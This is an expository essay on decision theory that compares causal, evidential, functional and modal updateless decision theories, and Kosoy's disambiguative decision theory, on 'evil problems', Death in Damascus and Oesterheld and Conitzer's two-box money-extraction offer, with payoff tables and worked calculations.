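*Cheating Death in Damascus* works through Joyce's solution with survival worth $1,000 and the journey costing $1. An agent who starts out 90% sure he will stay values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899. This makes him more inclined to flee, so he recalculates, and he repeats this until his probability of staying is 50.05%. The two options are then equally valuable, and Joyce permits either.

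On the $100 evil problem, the same procedure ends at 50%, where each option seems worth $50. The agent still has to take one. If the problem-setter can reproduce how the agent breaks the tie, the earlier run took the same option and the agent gets nothing.

A CDT agent can know this and still act as though it had an even chance. The philosopher Arif Ahmed shows this with a case in which fleeing is free and someone offers the man a coin for $1. Death can't predict how the coin will land, so letting it choose his city would give the man a 50% chance of survival instead of none. Under CDT, buying the coin is worth $499, while choosing at least one of the two cities directly is worth $500 or more, so he doesn't buy it.

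### EDT and FDT expect to lose either way

For an EDT agent on its own evil problem, taking either option is conclusive evidence that the earlier run took it too, so both options are worth nothing and the agent is indifferent between them.

This verdict is fragile, as a case from Yudkowsky and Soares shows. An agent chooses between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise do, and she has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If she almost always takes the $1, taking the $100 is evidence that a ray has hit her, so EDT recommends the $1.

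A similar possibility leads EDT to a contradiction on the evil problem. Suppose the agent is certain that her procedure returns option 1, but thinks there is a tiny chance that a ray will make her take option 2. If she learned that she was taking option 2, she would conclude that a ray had hit her and not the copy, and that she had won. Option 2 is therefore better news than option 1, so EDT recommends it. This contradicts her certainty that her procedure returns option 1.

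When an FDT agent imagines her procedure returning option 1, she imagines the copy returning it too, which leaves her with nothing. The same is true of option 2. A cosmic ray doesn't affect the comparison, because it is equally likely whichever option her procedure returns. She loses whichever option she takes, as Yudkowsky and Soares accept in their footnote about punishing anyone who acts like a copy of Fiona.

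FDT has an advantage over CDT when one of the losing options costs less. In Death in Damascus, Fiona, the FDT agent, recognises that she will die in either city, so she stays and saves the $1,000 it costs to flee. A CDT agent who follows Joyce's procedure flees almost half the time and still dies.

Fallenstein's logical-counterfactual test evaluates modal UDT on its evil problem in the same way. But the test derives each action's consequences from the formulas, whereas FDT needs them as input.

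### What FDT has to assume

Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for FDT requires a graph showing what else would change if the agent's decision function returned something different. They don't have a general method for constructing this graph, and they call finding one perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They also describe the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning as FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. They consider this difficulty technical rather than philosophical, noting that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction.

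Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, are less confident. An agent using such a graph would have to recognise its own algorithm even when it was disguised or rewritten in another programming language. It would also have to know how changing its output affects programs that merely correlate with it, such as another agent's rough model of it. They write that it isn't clear whether these questions are meaningful, or whether there is a satisfactory way to reason about logical counterfactuals.

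*Cheating Death in Damascus* likewise concedes that FDT needs a more developed theory, but it assumes that any correct theory will make copies of the same function change together. This assumption is enough for the simplest evil problem, because the victim is an exact copy of the agent and receives the same input. It doesn't settle what an agent like Bob should imagine about Alice, whose program differs from his only in the name.

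Schwarz doubts that we can suppose a mathematical falsehood. Everything follows from such a falsehood, so an agent imagining that FDT returns option 2 could conclude both that the copy returns option 2 and that it returns option 1. Schwarz also argues that the agent's probabilities would become incoherent, because she would presumably remain certain of the axioms of arithmetic even though they imply that her supposition is false.

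He asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". This is an ordinary possibility, because some agents choose A, even if they don't follow FDT. In Newcomb's problem, this supposition seems to favour taking one box, since a good predictor would have foreseen what that kind of agent does.

In an evil problem, however, the victim would return the same option even if the player were a different kind of agent. An FDT agent who used this supposition would therefore always prefer the option she didn't expect the victim to take, making her as unstable as a CDT agent. Schwarz doesn't discuss this case, but it suggests that FDT needs impossible suppositions to get its answer on evil problems, even though it can avoid them in Newcomb's problem.

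Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar variant of FDT, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They argue that this variant has the same difficulty. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has modelled the agent's actual function, so she must also imagine that model behaving differently, which is the same impossible supposition.

Agents who follow FDT can also do worse than agents who follow other theories when nobody is trying to make them fail. In an example from Schwarz, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he might well not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children. A man in the same position who follows CDT has no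 children and lives a much better life.

This closely resembles drnickbone's Problem 1. The father corresponds to the simulated agent, existing to finding box B full, and avoiding misery to the extra $1,000. The son who follows CDT benefits from the choice his father made because the father followed FDT.

### An offer the agent can refuse

So far the agent has had to choose between losing options, which makes it hard to blame a theory for losing. The theories recommend different choices once the agent can also walk away. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. A buyer may purchase at most one. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to take. The buyer and seller both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

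Whichever box the buyer chooses contains money with probability 0.25, so it is worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, and the buyer loses $0.25 on average. Not buying avoids this loss, so it seems to be the right choice.

CDT nevertheless recommends buying a box, whatever the buyer believes about the prediction:

1. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2. They add up to 1.
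2. Box 1 contains money unless the seller predicted box 1, so the probability that it does is p₀ + p₂. For box 2 the probability is p₀ + p₁.
3. These two probabilities add up to 2p₀ + p₁ + p₂, which is at least 1. At least one of them is therefore one half or more.
4. By CDT's calculation, that box is worth at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

As soon as the buyer has paid, he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty. He could have predicted before paying that he would regret the purchase.

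EDT and FDT both recommend buying nothing. If an FDT agent imagines her procedure returning "box 1", she also imagines that the seller probably predicted this output and left box 1 empty.

Oesterheld and Conitzer object that a CDT agent voluntarily loses money when he could have kept what he had. They don't require a theory to earn the maximum on every problem. A seller who can predict the agent also has a reason to make the offer, whereas nobody profits from setting up Newcomb's problem.

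The seller's offer isn't an evil problem, because she predicts the actual buyer. If she predicts every buyer equally well, nobody can do better than decline. CDT therefore fails on both of the comparisons that gave opposite results for modal UDT. An agent that always declines does better than the CDT agent, and the CDT agent would have done better if his own procedure had returned "decline".

We can turn the offer into an evil problem by having the seller run the same program no matter who is buying. The next table assumes that her predictions are perfect, that the buyer knows whose choice she predicted, and that a CDT agent she predicts ends up taking box 1. The amounts follow from the rules of the offer and don't come from Oesterheld and Conitzer.

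| Whose choice the seller predicts | CDT buyer | FDT buyer | Buyer that always takes box 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer's own | −$1 | $0 | −$1 |
| A CDT agent's | −$1 | $2 | −$1 |
| An FDT agent's | $2 | $0 | $2 |

An FDT agent declines to buy, so if the seller predicts an FDT agent's choice, both boxes contain $3. Other buyers can make a $2 profit, while an FDT buyer gets nothing. FDT still does worse than its rivals on its own evil problem, but it loses no money, whereas the CDT buyer in CDT's evil problem pays a dollar for an empty box.

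### Replies on behalf of CDT

One defense of CDT that Oesterheld and Conitzer consider is to deny that anyone could predict a CDT agent well enough. But the seller only needs to do slightly better than chance. If she is right 60% of the time, she can put any amount between $2 and $2.50 in the box she expects the buyer not to take. CDT will still recommend buying, and she will still profit. Most people are at least this predictable. One online program that plays rock-paper-scissors won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its code, she can predict it perfectly.

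A buyer with a coin that the seller can't predict could use it to choose a box at random, but CDT never strictly prefers tossing the coin. The seller can also discourage randomizing by emptying both boxes if she sees the buyer toss the coin.

A defender of CDT could instead say that the theory isn't meant for such cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer think few decision theorists will want to say this, because the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT's merits.

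Someone might also accept the loss, arguing that it is only an expected loss and that the two sides disagree about how to calculate expectations. To answer this, Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier choice that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The CDT buyer knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday, and he expects to lose $0.25 on average by doing so. He therefore pays the $0.20, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

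CDT's advice also changes over time in Newcomb's problem, where it recommends committing to one box before the prediction and taking both boxes afterwards. Causal theorists can explain that change by the agent's loss of power to influence the prediction. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction before either choice. The advice changes only because CDT treats a present choice differently from a future one.

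Causal theorists could also modify CDT. One proposal permits only options that still look best once the agent knows he will choose them. None of the three options passes, because an agent who knows he will take one box prefers the other, and an agent who knows he will decline expects both to be full and so would rather buy. Another proposal has the agent follow the plan he would have committed to before Monday. He then refuses to pay the $0.20, but when there is only the single offer, he still buys a box.

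A more promising repair gives the buyer several sets of probabilities instead of one, and he judges each option by the set that gives it the lowest expected payoff. If box 1 is probably empty under one set and box 2 is probably empty under another, he declines to buy. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that pays $1,000 more than taking one box under every set.

This repair works because declining is sometimes the best option. The buyer does better to keep his dollar if both boxes are empty or he would have picked the wrong one. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a case without this feature. The agent can go to Damascus or Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Immortality is worth $1,000. If he dies on Olympus, he gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501.

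| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent goes to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Agent goes to Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Agent climbs Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, the agent does worse on Olympus than in either city. Every standard version of CDT therefore rules out the climb, and using several sets of probabilities doesn't change this. A CDT agent goes to one of the cities, meets Death and gets nothing. An FDT agent considers only the cases in which she meets Death, so she compares $0, $0 and $500 and climbs the mountain. EDT also recommends the climb.

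A causal theorist can answer that nobody should choose an option that is worse in every column. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this begs the question. To compare two rows column by column, we have to imagine the agent's choice changing while Death stays put, and the theories disagree about whether to imagine that.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call their offer "a devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. That seems right if we judge a theory by what its followers earn, because the CDT buyer does worse than someone who refuses to play.

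### Modal UDT on the two-box offer

Modal UDT declines the offer, as FDT does, and we can check this without stipulating any logical counterfactuals. The calculation below is original and follows from the rules for levels. Suppose the seller runs modal UDT in advance and fills each box that it doesn't buy. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ mean that the player buys box 1, buys box 2 and declines, and let b₁, b₂ and b₃ mean the same for the victim. The outcomes, from best to worst, are to win, to keep one's money and to lose:

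- P₁(a) = (a₁ ∧ ¬b₁) ∨ (a₂ ∧ ¬b₂)
- P₂(a) = a₃
- P₃(a) = (a₁ ∧ b₁) ∨ (a₂ ∧ b₂)

Like Fallenstein's evil problems, this one is provably extensional. Modal UDT loses if it buys either box and keeps its money if it declines.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal UDT's action | buy box 1 | buy box 2 | decline |
| Modal UDT's outcome | loses | loses | keeps its money |
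| Outcome for an agent that always buys box 1 | loses | wins | wins |
| Outcome for an agent that always buys box 2 | wins | loses | wins |

As before, the agent tries each action once at the low levels, and from level 3 up it finds no proof that any action wins. It then looks for a proof that an action achieves the second-best outcome, keeping its money. Buying led to a loss at levels 0 and 1, so the agent finds no such proof for buying. It does find one for declining, so it declines. Listing the actions in a different order changes what the agent does at the low levels but not its final choice.

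Modal UDT therefore declines, both boxes are full, and an agent that always buys either box wins. But by Fallenstein's test, modal UDT would have lost if it had bought one. The version that uses PA+1 finds a proof that buying box 1 wins, so it buys the box and profits. If the seller runs the PA+1 version instead, that version declines too.

If the seller predicts whoever is playing, as in the original offer, modal UDT reasons about the same formulas and again declines. No other agent can do better in that case.

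### Replacing logical counterfactuals with beliefs

Modal UDT gets its counterfactuals from proof search, which works only for problems that can be written in logic. Vanessa Kosoy's disambiguative decision theory (DDT), presented in 2025, is meant for agents that reason with probabilities and learn from experience. It grew out of infra-Bayesianism, an approach to learning in which an agent's beliefs can be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one.

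An FDT agent needs to know, for each policy, what would happen if its decision function returned that policy. A DDT agent needs only a belief about what might happen, including what it might do itself. To evaluate a policy, it disregards possibilities that conflict with following that policy and considers the worst expected loss its belief allows among the rest. Oddly, adding the same amount to every loss can change its choice.

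Suppose a DDT agent faces the two-box offer built from its own program and believes that the copy always makes the same choice it does. When the agent evaluates buying box 1, it considers only the possibilities in which it buys box 1. In all of them, the copy bought box 1 as well and the box is empty. The same reasoning applies to box 2, so the agent declines the offer.

Kosoy uses FDT as the standard and shows that DDT doesn't always match it. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the predictor fills box B only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing it full. An agent that would take both boxes in that case never sees box B full, so its behaviour never reveals that policy. Its behaviour is also consistent with the policy of leaving the $1,000, which would have made it rich. DDT can't determine which of the two policies caused box B to be empty.

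Kosoy excludes such cases with a condition called pseudocausality, which requires that outcomes not depend on what the agent would do in situations with probability zero. More precisely, if an agent following one policy is certain to behave in a way that also fits a second policy, both policies must lead to the same probabilities of outcomes. The transparent version of Newcomb's problem fails this condition, but it passes if the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, because an agent who would take both boxes on seeing a full one then sometimes sees one.

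A weaker condition, stability, requires only that at least one best policy can't be confused in this way with a worse one. Kosoy states that DDT and FDT agree on every stable problem once the agent faces it enough times in a row.

Kosoy's examples don't include an evil problem, but a simple one seems to meet both conditions. The agent always gets to make its choice, and buying box 1, buying box 2 and declining are visibly different, so no behaviour fits more than one policy. If this inference is right, DDT agrees with FDT on the evil problem after enough repetitions: it treats two equally bad options as equally bad, and declines when it can.

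The inference assumes that when we imagine the agent acting differently, we also imagine the copy acting differently, as FDT requires. Kosoy acknowledges that it is unclear how to define such counterfactuals rigorously. DDT doesn't need them, since an agent that plays many times and never wins could come to believe that it always matches the copy.

But learning this doesn't help the agent win. If the problem-setter gives the copy the same history before each round, the copy learns the same thing and also declines. Both boxes are then full in every round, and an agent that always buys makes $2 each time.
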